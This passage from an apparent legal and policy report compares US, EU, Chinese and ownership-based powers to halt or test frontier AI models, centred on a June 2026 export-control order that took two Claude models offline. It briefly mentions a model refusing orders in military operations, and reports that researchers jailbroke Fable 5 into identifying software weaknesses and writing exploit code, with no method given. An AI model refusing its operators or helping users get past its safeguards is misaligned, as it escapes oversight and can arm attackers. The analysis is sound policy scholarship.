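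| Allocation | Probably not allowed | Arguable, if the government needs the computers for defence work |
| Information demand | Not allowed, though the government could ask for test results | Not allowed |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Not allowed, except as indirect pressure | Not allowed, except as indirect pressure |
| Presidential order without a statute | Probably not allowed | Probably not allowed |

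The government could get part of what the general test order would provide by placing a contract. If the Pentagon wanted to know whether a new model could help an enemy attack power stations, it might order 500 hours of testing and require the developer to do that work first. The developer could object if it did not sell such a service. It could also finish the tests, ignore the results and release the model on time, because the contract would not control its release dates.

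The allocation power offers an indirect way to halt training. It covers "facilities", which could include a data centre, so the president might stop training by assigning a developer's computers to military work for 90 days. But the military would need a real use for them. If officials left the computers idle, or said publicly that their aim was to stop a dangerous model, the developer could argue that the allocation was a pretext. The government would do better to argue that halting the model itself promotes national defence. The Act's wording is broad enough to permit that argument, but it would stretch the idea of allocating a resource and invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

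Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could also threaten to exclude a developer that released models without enough testing. A poorly tested model might refuse an order or behave unpredictably in an operation, and the majority accepted a similar concern about Claude. The developer could keep training and give up its military sales, as Anthropic in effect did when it kept its two limits. Exclusion would put the most pressure on a company that depended on defence contracts, and almost none on one that had never sold to the Pentagon.

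None of these powers clearly lets the government halt a model because it is dangerous. When officials took two Claude models offline in June 2026, they relied on export controls.

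## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, and most users did not get them back until 1 July. The department had used export-control law, which Congress wrote to govern what leaves the country, to take an AI model off the market because officials thought it was dangerous.

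### What the letter required

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. The company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. His department did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

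On its face, the order covered only people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, wherever they were. It did not stop Americans from using the models, but a German tourist in Chicago needed a licence, as did any Anthropic engineer in the country on a temporary visa.

Anthropic said it switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Location would not have been enough, since a foreign tourist in Chicago would have looked like an American. The company could have started asking for passports, but that takes time, and a wilful breach of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose,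 but the legal risk seems enough to explain the decision.

### What worried officials

The government gave no detailed public reasons at the time, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic, press reports and a former White House adviser.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to press reports, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the administration.

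*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only after the company refused. He compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon.

Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later reported that less capable models could find the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of them.

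Anthropic ran those tests and had an interest in the result, but the tests are specific enough for others to check, unlike Sacks's description. Both sides could also be giving honest accounts. An official who learns that someone has got past a safeguard may not know how much more the technique would let that person do, and accidentally releasing Mythos-level hacking ability would be serious.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, would not confirm to a congressional committee that Jassy had raised the alarm (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily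 strong.

Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a reprisal, but in Britain the Treasury lost the Bank Mellat case because it had singled out one bank without a reason particular to that bank.

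### Who lost access, and how it returned

The order affected people who posed no plausible threat. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, relied on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software also lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

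Access came back in two stages:

- **26 June.** Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" on an attached list, without a licence. Their foreign employees could use it, as could Anthropic's own. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number of organisations at around 100.
- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

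At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

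It is unclear how far these promises were conditions. Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget. In his earlier letter he mentioned a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had kept such a promise, or what would happen if it did not.

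### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually it publishes a list of controlled items, which a company can check to see whether it needs a licence to send one to a particular country.

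The department can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials have regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and they keep the letters secret. Kessler told Congress that a letter does not necessarily go through the review by other departments that a licence application does.

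The letter to Anthropic covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it, whereas a letter to a chipmaker might cover one buyer in Shanghai.

The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in the country, the rule treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer from India reads the secret design of a missile part in a Texas office, the company needs the same licence as it would to post the design to India, because the engineer can take the knowledge home.

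Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. The first is a rule that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. It concerns named countries, including China and Russia. The rule is therefore a poor basis for keeping a powerful hacking tool from Legion's programmers in Canada, though it is a reasonable one for keeping the tool from Chinese spies.

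The second ground was the 2018 Act's section on "interim controls" for emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had first followed the section's requirements for consulting other departments and notifying the public. The department could argue that a temporary control has to come before a long consultation. That argument would be stronger if the letter had set an end date instead of applying "until further notice".

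### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

The order's legality depends mainly on whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. A model's weights are probably technology that the department can control, and emailing them to Paris would be an export in the ordinary sense. But users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, only answers to the questions they send to Anthropic's computers.

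Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the department's position with the department's own rules. The deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the department explained that the mere possibility of obtaining technology is not a release. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export.

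The department's best reply is probably that a rival could distill a model, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, because a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program. Yet under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program does not count as a deemed export.

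Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, including some tools for cyber attacks. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a user abroad, Anthropic might well have exported controlled technology. This theory would support a ban on dangerous answers, but not easily a ban on harmless ones, such as help planning a holiday, unless the safeguards are so weak that officials cannot separate the two. Whether they were that weak was in dispute.

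In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the June order take the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. The bill is only moderate evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about whether a power already exists, but the critics' reading fits the department's past advice.

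The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, might have served the government better in one respect, because it already supports bans on providing some cloud services to Russia. However, it forbids controls on "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers fall into that category.

The department's case was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may handle the weights directly, and weakest for the ordinary users who made up nearly everyone affected. Barring those employees could also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

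### What a court could do about it

Courts have less room to review an export-control letter than to review the Pentagon's blacklisting. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US law for challenging officials' decisions. A developer therefore cannot use the latter Act to argue that a letter was arbitrary or badly reasoned, one of the grounds on which Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California.

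A company can still bring only two kinds of claim. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, for example by punishing the company for its speech, or that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The Supreme Court kept the second kind narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), indicating that an agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and defied a specific prohibition in a statute. A strained reading of the word "release" might not meet that test.

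Anthropic complied with the letter, disagreed in public and negotiated rather than suing, which was probably the quickest way to get its models back. Legion sued on 23 June in Washington, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority and that the harm to its business was "existential". Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the court little to suspend. Getting a ruling on such a letter would require the restriction to last, which a developer losing customers every day does not want.

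### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Its objection was that this should happen under a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The European Union has a power closer to that description in Article 93 of its AI Act, which applies to general-purpose AI models and gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the following procedure:

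1. **Gather evidence.** The Commission's AI Office can require documents from the developer under Article 91. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with outside experts if it wishes.
2. **Talk to the developer.** The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission asks for anything. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.
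3. **Request a measure.** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine the developer if it refuses.** The maximum is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act calls these measures requests, but they are directions, because a company can be fined for refusing one. The third step could have removed Fable 5 from the European market, but not from other markets.

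Developers have stronger safeguards in the EU than in the US. The Commission must normally give reasons and let the developer respond, allowing at least ten working days unless the matter is urgent. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. Under this procedure, Anthropic would at least have seen the case against Fable 5 in writing.

A weakness in the wording, though, is that Article 93, read literally, sets a looser test for recalling a model, the harshest measure, than for demanding that a developer reduce a risk. The Commission can make that demand only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so a court would probably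 expect solid evidence for a recall anyway.

A careful procedure is also slower. If the Commission received a report like Amazon's on a Friday, it could hardly evaluate the model and hear from the developer by that evening. It could shorten the hearing in an emergency, but would still have to justify doing so. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours partly because he skipped the steps that would have shown whether it was needed.

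The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is no settled practice to judge them by. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the published legal basis for these powers with the US government's approach to early access, which relies on a classified threshold.

### What Washington did next

That approach began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order provides for a voluntary process in which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and agree with it on which trusted partners should get them first.

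The letter to Anthropic gave every other developer a reason to accept an informal government request. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

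On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

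Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The new title does not by itself let Clayton command a company, but his existing post gives him some leverage. The intelligence director can exclude a supplier from intelligence contracts under the 2018 supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

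Legislation would give officials a firmer legal basis for stopping a release. The proposals in Washington include an AI Kill Switch Act, whose name recalls the shutdown amendments in the British Parliament. Until Congress passes such a law, officials must rely on persuasion or on statutes written for other purposes. Any new law would need to settle the questions left open by the June letter, above all what evidence officials must have and whether the developer may respond to it before the model goes offline.

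### The two test orders

| Power | General test order: put safety testing ahead of release dates | Specific test order: stop training one model for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Not allowed, though officials can seek promises about testing in return for lifting a control | Not allowed, though a letter could disrupt training that depends on foreign staff or foreign data centres |
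| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | Probably not allowed, though the Commission can require particular measures | Probably not allowed before the model is on the market |
| White House accord | No legal force | No legal force |

An export-control letter governs who may receive a technology, but not what a company does with its own model on its own computers. A developer with only American staff and data centres could therefore keep training while the letter was in force.

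Few developers are like that. If a third of the researchers on a training run were foreign nationals who worked with the weights, the department could require a licence for each of them and process the applications slowly. It could also stop a developer from sending a half-trained model to a data centre in Norway, which would clearly be an export. Either step might delay training by 90 days. But the department would have to cite a risk of the technology reaching a hostile country, and a general worry about the model's safety would not be enough.

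The general test order is further from what the law allows, although the department obtained something like part of it. Anthropic promised earlier government testing for Fable 5 and future models. It made these promises in a negotiation in which the government could keep its best product offline, and they do not require it to delay a release when a test goes badly.

Article 93 has the opposite gap. The Commission can use it to keep a model off the European market until the developer has reduced a serious risk, which achieves much of what the general order is for, one model at a time. But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could argue that this exemption no longer covers a developer retraining a model already on sale. It probably could not order a 90-day halt to training a new model that no customer has used, even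 if the developer were in Paris.

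## China: state instructions to private AI companies

Most of China's best-known AI developers are private companies. Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai have shares listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose founder still controls it. Chinese officials nevertheless influence which chips these companies buy, which of their staff may travel and who may own them. Officials base some instructions on published rules but give others in private meetings without citing any law, and the public learns of these from anonymous sources.

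### Registration and security assessment

In 2023, seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. The most important of these bodies for AI companies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm. In practice this covers most popular chatbots. Officials examine the service as part of the filing process, and companies normally wait for their registration before they launch. The regulator can therefore hold back a product without issuing an order, by not finishing its review.

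Only part of the assessment concerns the kind of safety that the two test orders cover. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot could meet these requirements and still be good at hacking.

After a launch, the provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors. If it finds that its model has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter. Retraining is therefore an ordinary duty in China, whereas the Pentagon would have struggled to make Anthropic retrain Claude under the Defense Production Act. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

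Article 2 exempts companies that research and develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so the Measures do not cover a model that is still in training.

An investigation in September 2026 gives some idea of how inspections work. Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers of secretly passing their customers' questions to Claude and training on the answers. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, the CAC sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to interview executives and staff. The regulator feared that sensitive military and police information had reached the United States, possibly in breach of China's data security laws. This account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site The Information. *La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot* (Bai, 2026) reported on 24 September that the regulator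 had not decided on any penalty.

### The National Intelligence Law

Western governments often cite Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017), under which any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Article 16 allows their officers to enter restricted premises, question people and collect files, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

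If an agency wanted a foreign diplomat's conversations with a Chinese chatbot, the developer would have little basis for refusing. The law punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but, according to an analysis in Lawfare, does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. It also does not require a judge to approve a request, whereas Britain requires this for its surveillance notices.

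China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help with intelligence work, which it defines broadly but which mainly means collecting information. So an official who wanted a developer to test its models for longer would need a different legal basis. Nobody outside the Chinese state can say how often intelligence agencies use the law on AI companies, because those who assist must keep the work secret.

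### Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for the organisation's activities. A large AI developer will easily have three members on its staff.

In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major business decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, its formal role is to promote party policy, encourage the company to obey the law and lead bodies such as the trade union. It has no general legal power to direct the managers.

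The committee's influence depends largely on who belongs to it. If its secretary is also a senior manager, the party's wishes reach the top of the company without an official having to contact it. Members are also subject to party discipline. But there is little public evidence of this influence, so it is difficult to tell whether a committee changed a decision or only endorsed what the founder already wanted.

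### The state's 1 per cent of ByteDance

ByteDance owns TikTok and makes Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit. It also gained the right to appoint one of the unit's three directors and chose a government official. State investors have taken similar stakes in Chinese units of Alibaba and the social media company Weibo.

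These "special management shares" resemble the golden shares that some Western governments have held. The shares give the investor almost no voting power. Its influence comes from rights set out in the company's articles or a separate agreement. These rights can include a board seat, access to information, and a say over content or certain major decisions.

The state's director, one of three on the board, can see the board's papers and object early, but the other two can outvote the state's director unless the articles of association require that director's consent. The director's authority also covers only that unit. ByteDance says the arrangement concerns its services in China and does not affect TikTok. If a different company in the group trains the model behind Doubao, the state's director has no vote on the training.

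The stakes were designed for news and social media, where officials care most about what the public sees. A board seat lets officials learn of a decision before the company carries it out, which an outside regulator may not be able to do, but it is a weak way to stop a training run.

### Four instructions from 2025 and 2026

The best-documented cases differ a good deal in how much law officials cited and how good the evidence is.

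| Case | Who acted | Legal basis given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | The CAC in 2025; unnamed authorities in 2026 | None reported | Unnamed sources |
| Foreign travel | Unnamed government agencies | None reported | Unnamed sources |
| Meta's purchase of Manus | The state planning agency | "Laws and regulations" | Official statement, though the travel bans on founders rest on unnamed sources |
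| AI companions | The CAC and four other bodies | Published rules | Published text |

#### Nvidia chips

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip and cancel their orders for it, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several had planned to buy tens of thousands.

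Giving up the H200, a much more powerful chip for training models, was a bigger loss for Chinese companies. They had ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each by January 2026, when officials summoned them and told them not to buy any unless necessary. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* reported that officials gave no reasons and did not say whether this was a formal ban. Officials also told customs agents not to let the chips in, so a company that bought them anyway would not have received them.

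Officials did not define "necessary" either. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests that they left it vague intentionally, so that Beijing could loosen the restriction later without withdrawing it. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 by August.

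#### Foreign travel

Chinese state companies have long controlled their executives' foreign travel. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that government agencies had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. The agencies chose people for their importance to the country as well as for their rank or employer. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans.

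In September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement now also covered the spouses and children of some executives. Chinese law allows officials to impose exit bans on citizens for national security reasons, but neither report says whether officials used this power.

The approvals make it harder for researchers to take their knowledge abroad, but they may also lead ambitious engineers to emigrate before becoming important enough to need permission.

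#### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents, was started in China by founders who closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved it to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, prohibited the investment and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* quotes the statement from the commission's office for reviewing the security of foreign investment, which cited only "laws and regulations".

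The order looked hard to enforce because Manus was a Singapore company with an American owner, but Beijing had leverage over the people involved. Sources told reporters that officials had summoned two of the founders in March and then barred them from leaving China. Someone briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning against similar deals, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

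Meta insisted that the purchase was lawful. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reported that Manus nevertheless announced on 11 August that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". A government can apparently exert power over a company that has moved abroad if the people who run it have to return home.

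#### AI companions

The July 2026 rules on human-like AI services are the most conventional of the four. They apply to apps that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional support, but not to customer service or work assistants. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and it may not offer virtual partners to children.

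The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is negligible for a company the size of ByteDance. An order to close a service is a more serious threat. If a service poses a significant safety risk, officials may also "interview" the company's head, and the company must then fix the problem. This turns a general rule into something close to a direction to one company.

Before the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw features that let users create their own AI characters, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

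### Does private ownership matter?

Some specialists think ownership matters very little. The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in 2015 that large Chinese companies resemble one another whoever owns them, because private ones also depend on the state's favour and carry out its policies. The chip instructions fit this view well, since companies gave up hardware they badly wanted even though no official had cited a law.

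Other specialists stress that officials need private developers to succeed. Angela Huyue Zhang, another law professor, has argued that China regulates AI more leniently than its strict-looking rules suggest because the government wants the industry to grow. Beijing's later handling of the H200 supports her argument. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing relented in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in the country's AI industry.

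In July the commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to three unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The companies would have lost foreign customers under such limits. The draft export controls that the government published in October covered 23 AI-related technologies, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), but foreigners could apparently still use Chinese models through apps and websites. The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology itself or installed it on servers abroad. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had treated a foreigner's use of Claude as an export.

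This reading of the draft comes from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which has an interest in reassuring foreign customers. According to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), the account also said that officials had consulted industry and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the procedures for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

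Both views can be right, because they concern different stages of a decision. A developer can use its success to bargain while officials are deciding what to demand, but it can hardly refuse once they have decided. Its freedom therefore depends on the government continuing to value what it does, which is much less secure than a right it could enforce in court.

### What a company can contest in court

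Chinese companies can sue the government under the Administrative Litigation Law. A developer could, for example, challenge a fine or an order suspending its chatbot. The agency would have to prove the facts and legal basis for its decision, and the court could annul the decision for weak evidence, unfair procedure or abuse of power. As written, these rules are similar to those for judicial review in Britain.

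The exceptions cover most of the instructions described above. A company cannot ask a court to strike down general rules such as those on AI companions. Courts also do not hear cases about "administrative guidance", meaning non-binding advice, and an official who tells a company in a meeting not to buy a chip can say this was only advice. The company could reply that customs officers were blocking the chips, but it might have no written record of the meeting. The Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, which presumably ruled out a challenge to the Manus order.

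A company can therefore contest a $15,000 fine over a companion app but probably not an order to undo a $2 billion purchase. A company that can sue may still choose not to, because it will need the same regulator's goodwill for its next product. Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, so a judge is unlikely to rule against a decision that senior leaders care about.

### The two test orders

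| Means | General test order: put safety testing ahead of release dates | Specific test order: stop training one model for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Registration rules | Not allowed as an order, though officials can hold back a public service until it passes its assessment | Not allowed if the model is not offered to the public |
| National Intelligence Law | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
| Party committee or state-appointed director | No power to order it alone, but either could press for it | No power to order it alone, but either could press for it |
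| Informal instruction | No clear legal basis, but the company would probably agree | No clear legal basis, but the company would probably obey |

Officials could achieve part of what the general test order would by using registration, one product at a time. They would first have to expand the assessment to include tests for dangers such as hacking. A company that wanted quick registration would then have a commercial reason to test early.

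For the specific test order, an official would probably just call the founder. China's broad national security laws might supply a legal basis if one were needed. The government could easily enforce the instruction because the founder, most of the engineers and the company's bank accounts are in China. Some of the computers may be abroad. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent must keep most of their US-licensed H200s outside mainland China. But an instruction to the managers would also cover those machines.

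Beijing's priorities are a bigger obstacle to a 90-day halt than the law is. The government let in the H200 chips because Chinese developers were short of computing power for training, and a halt would set one of them back again. Officials would need to believe that the model was dangerous enough to justify losing ground to American rivals.

An informal halt would also be hard for outsiders to verify. If the United States agreed to pause a similar model in return, it would have no published order or court record to check, and the Chinese government could lift the halt without announcing it.

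## State-owned AI developers, government shareholdings and nationalisation

A government that owns an AI developer can give it orders as an owner, without relying on a statute that grants a power of direction. It therefore need not meet the conditions in those statutes, such as showing that there is an emergency, consulting the company or telling the legislature. Company law still limits what an owner can do, and some of the leading American developers have share structures under which a government could own most of the stock but have very little control over the company.

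### What a shareholder can order

In Britain, the model articles are the standard rules that apply to a private company unless it writes its own. They put the directors in charge of the business, but article 4 lets the shareholders direct them, by special resolution, to take or refrain from taking "specified action". A special resolution needs 75 per cent of the votes, so if the government held three-quarters of the shares in an AI company that uses these articles, it could pass one alone. If it held every share, it could do so within a day.

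The phrase "specified action" limits this power to specific directions. An instruction to stop training one model would qualify, but an instruction to put safety first does not specify an action. The government could instead amend the articles to include that priority as a permanent rule, which requires the same 75 per cent majority.

With only 51 per cent, the government could do neither. It could still remove the directors and appoint others, since that takes a simple majority. The Companies Act 2006 requires 28 days' notice of such a vote, and the developer might release the model in that time. A careful government would therefore negotiate a faster procedure when it bought the shares.

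Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, gives shareholders less power. The board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise, so even a sole shareholder normally cannot order a training run to stop and must instead elect directors who will stop it. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to give a shareholder a contractual veto over named decisions, and a government could negotiate for one.

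The difference hardly matters to a sole owner, because directors tend to listen to someone who can dismiss them. It matters more when there are also private investors, since directors owe their duties to the company and not to whoever appointed them. British directors can safely obey a valid special resolution, though the other shareholders could go to court if the government treated them unfairly. In Delaware, other investors might sue directors who halted a profitable model only because an official had asked. Directors would be safer in a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where they must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits.

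Courts also have less to examine when a government acts as an owner. A judge can check whether a direction meets the conditions in the statute, but a minister does not usually have to meet such conditions to vote the government's shares.

### Owning OpenAI or Anthropic without controlling it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controls the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the stock but can appoint every member of the board. A government that bought 51 per cent of OpenAI would therefore still be unable to appoint any directors.

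US state governments have obtained some control over OpenAI without buying shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring in October 2025. In negotiations with them, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit's safety committee could require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a model's release. The attorneys general cannot order a halt themselves, because that decision belongs to the committee.

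Anthropic separates ownership from control even further. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that give their holders no claim on the company's money. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, and lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Class F share belongs to a company set up by the seven founders and carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters.

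Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, which carry the remaining 49.9 per cent of the general votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a government bought 51 per cent of the Class A shares, it would have about a quarter of the general votes and no say over the trust's directors. The founders could outvote it on everything else. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside their company, so four of them could presumably decide how to use the Class F share.

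NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can change the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The agreement that governs the trust is private, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders cannot check everything.

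### Four kinds of state-owned body

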